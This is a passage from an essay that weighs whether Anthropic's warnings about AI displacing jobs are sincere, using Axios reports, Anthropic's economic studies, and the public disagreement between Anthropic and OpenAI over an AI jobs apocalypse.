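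Fore reported that Amodei and his six co-founders had also committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, and that Amodei had warned of a concentration of wealth that "will break society". If they keep the promise, it will cost them billions. This suggests that they expect AI to make a few people extraordinarily rich, but it is weaker evidence of whether they expect engineers to lose their jobs.

Anthropic also publishes research that undercuts the warnings. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) described a January report, based on a sample from 2 million conversations with Claude, which found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model of 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Job prospects for office workers suffer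 only in scenarios where the economy grows faster than it ever has.

A company interested only in spreading alarm would not publish this. A cynic could reply that Anthropic benefits from both messages, because investors like to hear that AI replaces workers and employers like to tell their staff that it helps them. But if both are marketing, the cynic can't use either as evidence of what the company believes.

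### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, publicly took the opposite position on AI and jobs in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* contrasted two appearances from the same week. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

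Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to similar customers, and both need investors' money. If frightening people were a good way to sell AI, Altman would be giving up sales by reassuring them. The warnings may still suit Anthropic better, since it has long presented itself as the more safety-conscious company. Altman's optimism could also be self-serving, because people who aren't worried about their jobs are less likely to demand regulation.

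By Altman's own admission, his forecast about entry-level jobs was wrong, at least about timing, but it was apparently sincere. Amodei's range still has more than three years to run.

Overselling can also hurt business, because customers who buy AI expecting it to replace engineers can cancel when it doesn't. Axios reported that Uber's chief operating officer found the cost of AI "harder to justify" after the company had used up a year's budget, and that Microsoft was winding down some of its Claude Code licenses.

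The same article reported that Meta had laid off nearly 8,000 people while planning to spend at least $125 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects that year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said that AI is expensive and that layoffs can offset the cost. Jobs that companies cut to help pay for AI would add to the unemployment Amodei predicted, even if AI couldn't do the work.
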